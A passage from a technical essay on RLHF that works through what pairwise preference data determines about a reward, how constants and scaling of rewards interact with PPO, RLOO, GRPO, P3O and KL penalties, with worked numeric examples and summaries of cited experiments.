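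What comparisons determine about a reward depends heavily on the assumption that the noise is the same everywhere. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) stress that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices alone without assuming something about how the noise is distributed. They propose using response times as extra evidence, and prove that under a simple condition on those times, choices reveal preferences without such an assumption. People generally decide more slowly when two options are close in value, so a quick choice suggests a larger gap. Preference datasets for language models seldom record response times.

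### When A always beats B

Error-free labels can carry less information than noisy ones, because a labeller who never errs leaves no frequencies from which to estimate the gaps in reward between options. Skalse and colleagues note that the noise they assume reveals the size of these gaps, but that many other kinds of decision noise would not.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, one label comparing two responses provides $p(1-p)$ of information about the gap between their rewards, where $p$ is the chance that the better response wins. The standard error of a gap estimated from 100 labels on one pair is therefore about 0.23 when the gap is 1, 0.47 when it is 3 and 2.0 when it is 6. Sun and colleagues find the same factor in their error bound for neural reward models and conclude that labellers should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

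If A wins every comparison with B, the loss on that pair is $\log(1 + e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the reward gap between them. The loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. It always falls as the gap widens, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policy then never produces B, however strong the KL penalty. This is because the optimal odds of A over B contain the factor $e^{g/\beta}$, which is infinite for every $\beta$.

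Unanimous labels are common even where people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, five labellers will all choose A about a third of the time. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which is trivially unanimous. If each pair is fitted separately, the best-fitting reward gap is therefore infinite for nearly every pair in such a dataset.

In practice the gaps stay finite because training stops. Consider gradient descent on one gap, starting from zero, with the pull $1 - \sigma(g)$ from the loss. Solving $dg/dt = 1/(1+e^{g})$ gives

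$$g + e^{g} = t + 1,$$

where $t$ is the amount of training (the number of steps times the step size). The gap is 2.2 at $t = 10$, 4.6 at $t = 100$ and 6.9 at $t = 1000$. It grows like the logarithm of training time and has no natural stopping point.

Regularisation gives the reward gap $g$ a finite best value. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2} g^2$ added to the loss, the best gap is 1.6 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 3.4 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 5.2 for $\lambda = 0.001$. Label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% with a lower one, has a similar effect. A target of 90% gives a gap of 2.2, and a target of 95% gives 2.9. The labels are the same in all these cases, so the size of the gap depends on the penalty or target the engineer chooses.

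A real network can't fit each gap separately, which limits the damage. If it represents 100 pairs similarly and labellers favoured the same kind of response in 80 of them, the single gap that best fits them all is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. The gap then reflects how often labellers agreed across similar cases, which is at least evidence about people. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models in ordinary RLHF end up underfitted, and argue that this is crucial to keeping the final policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection.

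### How the pairs are built

To build many datasets, engineers draw $N$ responses to a prompt, have a person or a model pick the best, and pair the winner with one of the others, instead of starting from a random pair. This choice affects the reward gaps even with unlimited data.

The reason lies in a result from Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Suppose the chosen response comes from a distribution $p_+(y \mid x)$ and the rejected one comes independently from $p_-(y \mid x)$. Then a Bradley-Terry fit with enough data and a flexible enough model recovers

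$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

up to a constant for each prompt. The score of a response measures how much more often it turns up among the chosen than among the rejected, so it depends on how engineers generated both.

In their study of best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues work out this ratio for a winner chosen from $N$ draws and a rejected response drawn separately from the same model. Take the three responses A, B and C, in that order of quality, and let the model produce each a third of the time. The formula then gives these rewards:

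| N | Chance that the best draw is A, B, C | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56%, 33%, 1 in 9 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 80%, 19%, 1 in 81 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 96%, 4%, 1 in 6,561 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

The calculation uses only the order of the true rewards. The dataset and the learned reward are therefore the same whether B is almost as good as A, as in (2, 1.9, 0), or almost as bad as C, as in (2, 0.1, 0). Pukdee and colleagues prove that the target always keeps the true ranking and that the gaps between its values grow roughly in proportion to $N$.

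The gaps also depend on the model that generates the responses. With $N = 4$, the gap between A and C is 3.5 if the model produces B 20% of the time (and A and C equally often), but 5.9 if it produces B 60% of the time. A larger share of intermediate-quality responses widens the gap, even though people's judgments of A and C are unchanged.

These gaps are finite only because the separately drawn response is sometimes better than the "chosen" one, which makes those labels wrong. Usually, the rejected response is instead picked at random from the same $N$ candidates or is the worst of them. The chosen response then always has the higher true reward, so the best-fitting gaps are infinite again. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the model class limits the size of the rewards, the fitted gaps approach those of the separate-draw version as $N$ grows.

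The experiments measured accuracy, and the best $N$ depended on the number of labels. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$. With 131,072 pairs of synthetic data, $N = 2$ was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N = 8$, because a large $N$ leaves few comparisons among middling responses. Choosing $N$ for accuracy also sets the spacing of the rewards, probably unintentionally.

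When people's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted reward also depends on how often each pair is compared. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, with each pair weighted by its frequency in the data. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. The fitted reward gap between A and C is close to 2 if nearly all comparisons are A against B or B against C, but close to 0.4 if nearly all are A against C.

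### How far apart the network places two responses

The network's own representations also affect how fast a gap grows. In the design described above, a gap equals $w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$, where $h_c$ and $h_r$ represent the chosen and the rejected response. Xie and colleagues show that the gradient for $w$ has size

$$\big(1 - \sigma(g)\big)\,\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert,$$

that is, the prediction error times the distance between the two representations. They derive a similar upper bound for the rest of the network. One step of size $\eta$ on $w$ therefore widens the gap by $\eta\,(1-\sigma(g))\,\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert^2$. Take two pairs that the model currently scores as ties, one with a distance of 10 and one with a distance of 1. A step of 0.01 opens a gap of 0.5 in the first pair and 0.005 in the second.

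The distance between two responses often has little to do with how much their difference matters. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request look very different, while a correct program and one with a fatal bug may be almost identical. Xie and colleagues found that gradients grew with distance even among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors. Of the four RewardBench categories, Reasoning had both the closest pairs and the weakest gradients.

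Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average. They trained reward models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each, starting from Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Base model, training data | Reasoning: standard loss | Reasoning: NormBT | Average: standard loss | Average: NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
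| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemma, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

The gains came mostly from pairs with similar representations, as the explanation predicts. Accuracy in some other categories fell slightly; Llama trained on Skywork lost about 2 points on Chat. The experiments support the claim that distance between representations distorts what a reward model learns, but they measure the distortion through rankings, so they don't show how much of the spacing between a finished model's rewards comes from distance. NormBT would reduce the effect but not remove it. It evens out the size of the updates, so a step on $w$ widens a reward gap in proportion to the distance instead of its square.

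### If only the order has to be right

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model exists to pick out good responses, so it need not predict choice frequencies accurately. They require only that the learned reward be an increasing function of the true one, a property they call order consistency. Bradley-Terry training is one way to get this property. They propose another method, which ignores the pairing, labels each response as a winner or a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

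The classifier estimates how often a response wins against the responses it is compared with. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and labellers choose according to these rewards and compare all three pairs equally often. Then A wins 81% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 19%. The log-odds are 1.4, 0 and −1.4, so the order is right, but the gap between adjacent responses is 1.4 instead of 1.

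Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using six base models, two datasets (one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness) and simulated labels with error rates from 5% to 38%. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as errors increased, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. They tested every run with best-of-n sampling, drawing 500 responses, keeping the one with the highest reward and scoring it with the labelling model. This selection depends only on the order of the rewards. Training a policy with PPO for each run would have taken too much compute, so the results don't show whether a policy gradient method would do equally well with the altered gaps between rewards.

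## Adding a constant to the reward

Comparisons don't determine the constant added to all rewards for a prompt, so two reward models that fit the same labels equally well may score the same three responses (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10). Both models give the same best policy under a KL penalty and the same exact policy gradient. PPO can still make opposite updates from them on the same sample, because it compares each reward with the prediction of a value function that may not have learned the constant yet.

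### Where the constant cancels

The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Adding $b(x)$ to every reward multiplies each of these terms by $e^{b(x)/\beta}$, and it multiplies their sum, the normaliser $Z(x)$, by the same factor:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y)+b(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y')+b(x))/\beta}} = \frac{e^{b(x)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{e^{b(x)/\beta}\; Z(x)} = \pi^*(y \mid x).$$

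DPO rests on this fact. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, sort all rewards into classes by shift equivalence. Their first lemma is the familiar fact that rewards in one class predict the same preferences, and their second says that they have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. Their main theorem adds that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, every class contains a reward that comes directly from some policy $\pi$. This reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more probable the response is under $\pi$ than under the reference policy. The proof subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class. What remains has the required form, and $\pi$ is the optimal policy.

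With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that produces A, B and C equally often, $\log Z$ is 1.31 for rewards of (2, 1, 0) and 11.31 for rewards of (12, 11, 10). Subtracting $\log Z$ from each reward gives (0.69, −0.31, −1.31) in both cases. DPO can therefore fit a policy directly to the comparisons without ruling out any set of preferences that a separate reward model could represent. The requirement that probabilities sum to one fixes the reward level.

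The policy gradient ignores the constant for a similar reason. The constant contributes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[b(x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = b(x) \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

This holds for the exact average over responses, but not for a single sample. Suppose a policy has one adjustable score per response (a logit) and currently produces A, B and C equally often. The exact gradient for the three logits is (1/3, 0, −1/3) under either reward. If the algorithm samples only C and uses no baseline, the sampled gradient under (2, 1, 0) is zero, because C's reward is 0. Under (12, 11, 10) it is (−3.3, −3.3, 6.7), a large push towards the worst response. Averaged over the three possible samples, the two rewards give the same gradient, but the sampled gradients vary far more under the second.

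Rafailov and colleagues note that the baseline term $\beta \log Z(x)$ doesn't affect the optimal solution, but that leaving it out could give the policy gradient high variance and make learning unstable. A learned value function can replace it, but it can be hard to train. Some earlier projects instead subtracted the reward of a human-written answer to the same prompt, which also removes the constant.

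### How the constant enters PPO's advantages

Wu and colleagues prove that PPO is not invariant under shift equivalence if the value function starts from the same parameters for both rewards. In the simplest case, a one-token response, the advantage is $r(x,y) - V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the value function's prediction. Adding $b(x)$ to the reward leaves the advantage unchanged only if $V(x)$ also rises by $b(x)$. At the start of training, $V(x)$ is the same for both rewards, so the advantages differ by $b(x)$.

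Suppose the value function predicts 1, which is right for (2, 1, 0) if the policy produces the three responses equally often:

| Sampled response | Advantage under (2, 1, 0) | Advantage under (12, 11, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +11 |
| B | 0 | +10 |
| C | −1 | +9 |

When C is sampled, the update lowers its probability under the first reward, (2, 1, 0), and raises it under the second, (12, 11, 10). With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a starting probability of 33%, clipping stops C's gradient once its probability has fallen below 27% under the first reward or risen above 40% under the second.

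For longer responses, PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which combines the value function's predictions at successive tokens. Number the tokens from 0 to $T-1$ and let $V(s_t)$ be the prediction just before token $t$. The error at one step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and the advantage is a discounted sum of the errors from that token onwards:

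$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + \dots + (\gamma\lambda)^{T-1-t}\,\delta_{T-1}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the sum looks ahead. The discount factor $\gamma$ is normally 1 in RLHF. Since the reward model scores only the finished response, a constant $b(x)$ changes only the last error, $\delta_{T-1}$. Each token's advantage therefore changes by

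$$\hat A'_t - \hat A_t = (\gamma\lambda)^{T-1-t}\, b(x).$$

Wu and colleagues give the exponent as $T-t+1$, which appears to be a mistake, since the last token's own error has a weight of 1. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) write the same sum with a final exponent of $T-t-1$. The proof works with either exponent because $b(x)$ can be any number, so it can make any token's advantage positive or negative.

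With $\lambda = 0.95$, adding a constant of 10 to the reward raises the last token's advantage by 10. The increase is 6.0 for the token ten places earlier, 0.8 at fifty places earlier and 0.06 at a hundred places earlier. With $\lambda = 1$, the constant raises every token's advantage by 10.

At $\lambda = 1$, the constant is an ordinary baseline error, which adds noise without changing the expected update. At $\lambda = 0.95$, it also changes the expected update if responses vary in length. Suppose the policy could either end the response or continue for fifty more tokens. The constant adds 10 to the advantage of ending and 0.8 to the advantage of continuing. Until the value function adjusts, a positive constant therefore pushes the policy toward short responses and a negative one toward long responses, even though labellers expressed neither preference.

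Clipping can prevent the constant from cancelling even for responses of one token. Let a batch contain A, B and C in equal shares, and let PPO take many steps on it. Without clipping, the objective is the sum of each response's new probability times its advantage, and a constant adds the same amount for every policy. With clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the best policy for the batch depends on the error in the value function:

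| Value function's prediction | Advantages of A, B, C | Policy that maximises the clipped objective |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1, 0, −1 | A at least 40%, C at most 27% |
| Too low by 10 | +11, +10, +9 | A 40%, B 40%, C 20% |
| Too high by 10 | −9, −10, −11 | A 47%, B 27%, C 27% |

If the prediction is too low, B gains as much as A, because raising A's probability above 40% no longer improves the objective and B is the next best place to put probability. This effect is probably small in practice, because an optimiser that takes one to four steps per batch seldom gets near these limits. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average in its RLHF runs.

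### Updates built from differences

A reward that carries information only in its differences suggests an update that uses only differences. Wu and colleagues derive one by choosing the policy's average reward as the baseline. For one prompt, the gradient is

$$\sum_{y_1} \Big(r(y_1) - \sum_{y_2} \pi(y_2)\, r(y_2)\Big) \nabla \pi(y_1) = \sum_{y_1, y_2} \big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\, \pi(y_2)\, \nabla \pi(y_1).$$

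The equality holds because the probabilities $\pi(y_2)$ sum to one, so $r(y_1)$ can move inside the second sum. Swapping the names $y_1$ and $y_2$ and averaging the two versions gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi}\left[\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\, \nabla \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right].$$

The algorithm draws two responses to a prompt and shifts the odds towards the one with the higher reward, in proportion to the reward gap. If it draws A and C, the gap is 2 whether the rewards for A, B and C are (2, 1, 0) or (12, 11, 10). The constant cancels within every pair, so it adds no noise even in the smallest batch.

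Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) combines this gradient with PPO's clipping. One version clips the two responses' probability ratios separately, and the other clips the change in the odds between them. P3O treats the whole response as one action and needs no value function. Wu and colleagues prove that both P3O and an online form of DPO are invariant under shift equivalence. This form of DPO draws pairs from the current policy and labels them with the probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$.

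REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) arrives at the same place from the side of noise reduction. It draws $k$ responses and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r(x,y_j).$$

Ahmadian and colleagues compare this baseline to a value function without parameters, re-estimated at every step. The baselines for the three responses are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 under rewards (2, 1, 0), and 10.5, 11 and 11.5 under (12, 11, 10). Their advantages are 1.5, 0 and −1.5 in both cases. Lambert explains that leaving out a response's own reward makes the baseline independent of that response, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

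Before clipping, P3O is equivalent to RLOO with $k = 2$, although the two methods are derived differently. With two responses, RLOO's advantages are $r(y_1) - r(y_2)$ and its negative, and the average update is the pairwise gradient above. With more responses, the update is the average of the pairwise gradient over all pairs in the group.

Subtracting a running average of rewards over all prompts removes a constant that is the same for every prompt, but not one that varies by prompt. If every gardening answer has 5 added to its score and every tax answer has 5 subtracted, the running average doesn't change, so the advantages are 5 too high for gardening answers and 5 too low for tax answers.

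### The P3O experiments

Wu and colleagues tested P3O in 2023 on two standard tasks. For summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), they used a policy with 6 billion parameters. For answering questions (Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset), they trained policies with 1 billion and 6 billion parameters. They scored responses with 6-billion-parameter reward models built on GPT-J, and compared P3O with PPO, online DPO and the fine-tuned models from which training started.

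Every 500 steps they measured a policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the starting model. Plotting one against the other gives a frontier that shows how much reward an algorithm gains at a given KL divergence. On question answering, P3O's reward was 0.1 to 0.3 higher than PPO's and DPO's at the same KL divergence, for both model sizes. On summarisation, P3O reached almost the highest reward of any method, and DPO matched it only at a 25% higher KL divergence.

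They then took each method's highest-reward checkpoint on question answering and asked GPT-4 which of two answers was more helpful. P3O won 57.0% of comparisons with PPO and 69.3% with the starting model. Against DPO it won slightly more than half. The checkpoints differed in several ways:

| | P3O | Online DPO | PPO | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.302 | −0.298 | −0.613 | −1.195 |
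| KL divergence per response | 9.8 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Average length in tokens | 80 | 89 | 109 | 113 |

The comparison was reasonably fair to PPO. Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for PPO, used the same rate for the other algorithms, and gave every algorithm the same number of responses. In the GPT-4 comparison, P3O had moved further from the starting model than PPO had, but the frontiers account for this difference.

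The results can't show that invariance caused the gain, though. Unlike PPO, P3O ignores constants, has no value function to train, and updates whole responses instead of tokens. Any of these differences could explain the better frontier. A direct test would train PPO twice, once on a reward model and once on a copy with a different constant added for each prompt, and compare the policies. Wu and colleagues didn't run this experiment. Their theorem proves that the updates can differ, but the size of the difference in a full training run is unknown.

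### When the value function catches up

The difference should shrink during training. The value function learns by regression on observed rewards, so its predictions will rise by $b(x)$ at every token if it can represent the constants. The constant then cancels in every error $\delta_t$, and PPO's advantages are the same as they were without it. If each batch removes a tenth of the remaining prediction error, an error of 10 falls to 1.2 after 20 batches and to 0.05 after 50.

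A constant shared by all prompts is easy for the value network to absorb, since it only has to adjust a single number. A constant that differs between prompts is harder because the network has to predict it for each new prompt, and any part it can't predict remains in the advantages.

Engineers also have ways to avoid the problem. OpenAI initialised InstructGPT's value function from the reward model, so a constant in the reward model's output could carry over to the initial value function, which would break the theorem's assumption of identical starting value functions. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's average advantage, which removes the effect of a constant shared by all prompts when $\lambda = 1$, but not of constants that vary by prompt.

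So a constant mostly affects the early part of training, or prompts whose reward level the value function predicts badly. It can still do lasting harm, because a bad baseline does more than make the updates noisier.

### Baselines can change where learning ends up

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on bandit problems, in which a policy repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms, and receives a reward. Lowering the baseline by 0.5 has the same effect on every update as adding 0.5 to every reward, so the results apply directly to adding a constant.

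Comparing two baselines with equal variance separates the effect of noise from any other effect of the baseline. The variance of the sampled gradient is a quadratic function of the baseline, minimized at some value $b^*$. The baselines $b^* + \epsilon$ and $b^* - \epsilon$ therefore produce the same variance, and they also produce the same expected gradient. If only noise mattered, they should work equally well.

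In one experiment, three arms gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially chose the worst arm 88% of the time. With the baseline raised by 0.5, all fifteen runs ended at the best arm. With the baseline lowered by 0.5, the policies settled quickly, some of them on the second-best arm.

If the baseline is too low, nearly every sampled arm has a positive advantage and becomes more probable, so the policy repeats whichever arms it happened to sample first. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. If the baseline is too high, a sampled arm tends to lose probability, so the policy keeps trying other arms.

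They prove that the commitment can be permanent. With two arms that give rewards of 1 and 0 and a fixed negative baseline, the policy has a positive chance of choosing the worse arm forever. This can happen even though the expected gradient always points the right way, because each draw of the worse arm makes the better one less likely to be drawn. If the better arm's probability starts at 10% and halves every time, the chance of never drawing it is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. In their simulations with a baseline of −1, equivalent to rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs ended at the worse arm, depending on the step size. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this, because drawing either arm would then make the better one more likely.

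Minimizing variance can even make the learned policy worse. Chung and colleagues construct a problem with three arms in which the minimum-variance baseline may lead to a suboptimal policy, while a noisier baseline, set between the best and second-best rewards, leads to the best policy with certainty. In another of their experiments, an agent had to cross a grid of four rooms to reach the best of three goals. Policies trained with low baselines lost their randomness sooner and tended to get stuck. When the baseline was lowered by 1, the agent ended up unable to reach any goal in the time allowed.

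*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same kind of algorithm reaches the best policy with probability 1 when the baseline is the policy's true average reward. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, which keeps the best arm's probability from vanishing. Lower variance can't be the reason, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline.

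It is hard to say how much of this carries over to language models. The theorems concern natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the sampled arm, so it takes very large steps on rare arms. Chung and colleagues prove that with the ordinary gradient and two arms, the policy eventually reaches the best arm. In practice, a negative baseline could still leave it stuck near the wrong arm for a long time. RLHF also averages over many responses per step, and a KL penalty keeps the policy from becoming deterministic. These differences should all weaken the effect.

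Still, the mechanism requires only that whatever the policy samples gets a positive advantage, which happens in PPO while the value function is too low. By the time the value function has learned the constant, the policy may already have stopped sampling some responses that it would otherwise have explored, and learning the right baseline later doesn't bring them back.

### Responses from an older policy

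The proof that a constant drops out of the expected update assumes that the responses come from the current policy. Large training runs often break this assumption, since some machines generate responses while others update the policy. If the responses come from an older policy $\mu$, a constant $b$ in the reward adds

$$b\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

which is zero only when $\pi$ and $\mu$ agree. This is the gradient for imitating the older policy's responses, good and bad alike. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives this reading of AsymRE, a method from Meta that lowers the group-average baseline by a constant on purpose.

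Weighting each response by $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ would restore the cancellation. For a long response, this weight is a product of hundreds or thousands of ratios, one per token, and its variance typically grows exponentially with length. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that, without this weight, the optimal policy stays a resting point of training only if the reward includes the KL penalty and the baseline takes one particular value at the optimum. For a single prompt, that value is $\beta \log Z(x)$. The group's average penalised reward equals this value at the optimum, because every response then has the same penalised reward.

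In the running example, suppose the older policy and the reference policy both produce A, B and C equally often, with $\beta = 1$ and rewards (2, 1, 0). With the group average as the baseline, training settles at the optimal policy, which produces them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With a baseline 1 too low, it settles at 50%, 32% and 18%, roughly halfway back to the older policy.

Pulling the policy back like this can be useful when data are limited. Cao and colleagues prove that a small reduction in the baseline discourages responses that the older policy rarely produced. The trained policy is then guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, whereas without the reduction their guarantee holds only if the data cover every policy that training might consider. The reduction they use shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

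There is less experimental support. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared AsymRE with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks after off-policy training. AsymRE averaged 48.4 and GRPO averaged 46.4, but AsymRE scored lower on three benchmarks. Standard GRPO also rescales its advantages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

A fixed reduction in the baseline also makes wrong answers more probable on the hardest prompts, because it gives them a positive advantage. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. Without the reduction, the baseline is the group's success rate $p$, and a wrong answer has the advantage $-p$. The algebra in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) covers any fixed offset to this baseline. With a reduction of 0.1, a wrong answer's advantage is −0.4 when half the answers are correct, zero when a tenth are,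 and +0.05 when one in twenty is.

### From value functions to group averages

ByteDance's 2025 method, Pairwise-RL, removes the constant from the reward itself. Xu and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry scores are poorly calibrated across prompts, so they give every training prompt an anchor answer and use as the reward the probability that the policy's response beats it. With ordinary scores, this probability would be $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y^*))$, where $y^*$ is the anchor, and any constant added to all of a prompt's scores would cancel. Their reward model instead takes both answers as input and estimates the probability that one is better than the other. They run it with the answers in both orders and average the results, so that an answer identical to the anchor scores exactly 0.5.

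The zero point now depends on the anchor. Xu and colleagues drew several answers from the starting model and used an ordinary reward model to pick one as the anchor. A single random answer gave a final score of 39.2 on their internal tests, the best of five gave 40.7 and the best of thirty gave 41.7. The worst of five also beat a random answer, with a score of 40.1. They attribute this to consistency, since a random answer may be good on one prompt and poor on the next, which changes what a given reward means. That fits the idea that uneven reward levels across prompts do harm. But changing the anchor also changes the gaps between responses, because of the logistic function, and the worst of five beat a random answer by less than one point.

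Pairwise-RL kept PPO's value function, which must predict a reward that depends on the anchor. Including the anchor in the value function's input worked better than leaving it out on five of six skills, for example 39.5 against 36.8 on reasoning.

In the main comparison, which used a 70-billion-parameter model, Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for standard PPO. It gained three to four points on two public reasoning benchmarks and lost 1.5 points on a coding benchmark. In a test with smaller models, the pairwise reward model was also more accurate than the ordinary one on in-house data (69.5% against 65.8%). As with P3O, the experiment changed several things at once, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the constant alone.

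Most of the field has since dropped the value function, which deals with the constant, although that was usually not the reason for dropping it. Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that PPO was needlessly complicated for RLHF, where it must keep up to four large models in memory and training starts from a policy that already concentrates on a few likely tokens. In their experiments with Pythia and Llama models, a plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO consistently beat both PPO and DPO. PPO also earned more reward the closer $\lambda$ was to 1.

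Their results are a useful check on Wu and colleagues' explanation. A plain policy gradient with a learned or running-average baseline outperformed PPO, although it also isn't invariant to adding a constant per prompt. Something other than invariance must account for at least that part of the gain, likely the bias from using $\lambda < 1$ with an imperfect value function.

GRPO and RLOO both subtract an average over responses to the same prompt, so a constant added to every reward for that prompt cancels exactly, from the first batch onwards. GRPO also rescales the reward by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which the constant does not change. The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that RLOO uses less memory than PPO and reduces variance. According to Cao and colleagues, the objectives that work in practice for off-policy training similarly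 combine a KL penalty with a group average and use no value function.

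## Multiplying the reward

Doubling every reward turns (2, 1, 0) into (4, 2, 0). Both sets of rewards rank every response and every gamble between responses the same way, but training on them often produces different policies, because training weighs the reward against quantities that don't double, such as the KL penalty, the optimiser's thresholds or a second reward. GRPO removes the scale by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which solves some of these problems but creates others.

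### A larger reward acts like a smaller β

Multiply the reward in the KL-penalised objective by a positive number $c$, and then take $c$ outside:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,r\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

The factor in front of the bracket doesn't affect which policy scores highest. Training on $c\,r$ with coefficient $\beta$ therefore has the same optimal policy as training on $r$ with coefficient $\beta/c$. With a reference policy that produces A, B and C equally often, the optimal policies are:

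| Rewards | β | Share of A, B, C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.27 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 1 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 0.66 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 0.66 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.27 |

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of KL divergence, so its effect depends on the scale of the reward. In a learned reward, that scale depends on how noisy the labellers were and how long the reward model was trained. In the earlier calculation for a pair with unanimous labels, ten times more training widened the reward gap from 4.6 to 6.9. For that pair, this has the same effect on the optimal policy as cutting $\beta$ by a third. Copying $\beta$ from another recipe is therefore risky if the reward model is different.

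In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeat the RLHF pipeline four times, fitting a new reward model to fresh labels each time. To compare reward models, they first rescale the scores to mean zero and variance one, so that affinely equivalent rewards count as equal. Their reason is that an affine change doesn't alter how a reward ranks policies. This holds when policies are ranked by average reward, but they train the policies with PPO at a fixed $\beta$ of 0.0001, and at a fixed $\beta$ the scale of the reward affects which policy is optimal.

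In their experiments, the effect on the optimum is probably negligible. With such a small $\beta$, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, so the optimal policy almost always gives a top-scoring response at any plausible scale. Wolf and colleagues also plot their results against the KL divergence that each policy reached, which is a sensible precaution because $r$ and $c\,r$ lead to the same set of optimal policies as $\beta$ varies.

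### Without the penalty, scale changes the steps

Without a KL penalty, $c$ multiplies the whole objective, so the optimal policy stays the same. $c$ also multiplies the gradient, so plain gradient ascent takes steps $c$ times as long, as it would with a learning rate $c$ times as large. In the earlier example with three logits, doubling the rewards changes the gradient from (1/3, 0, −1/3) to (2/3, 0, −2/3). Longer steps can still change where training ends up, because the policy may put most of its probability on one response before the others have been sampled enough.

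Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant of it, which cancels much of this. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and it moves the parameter by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

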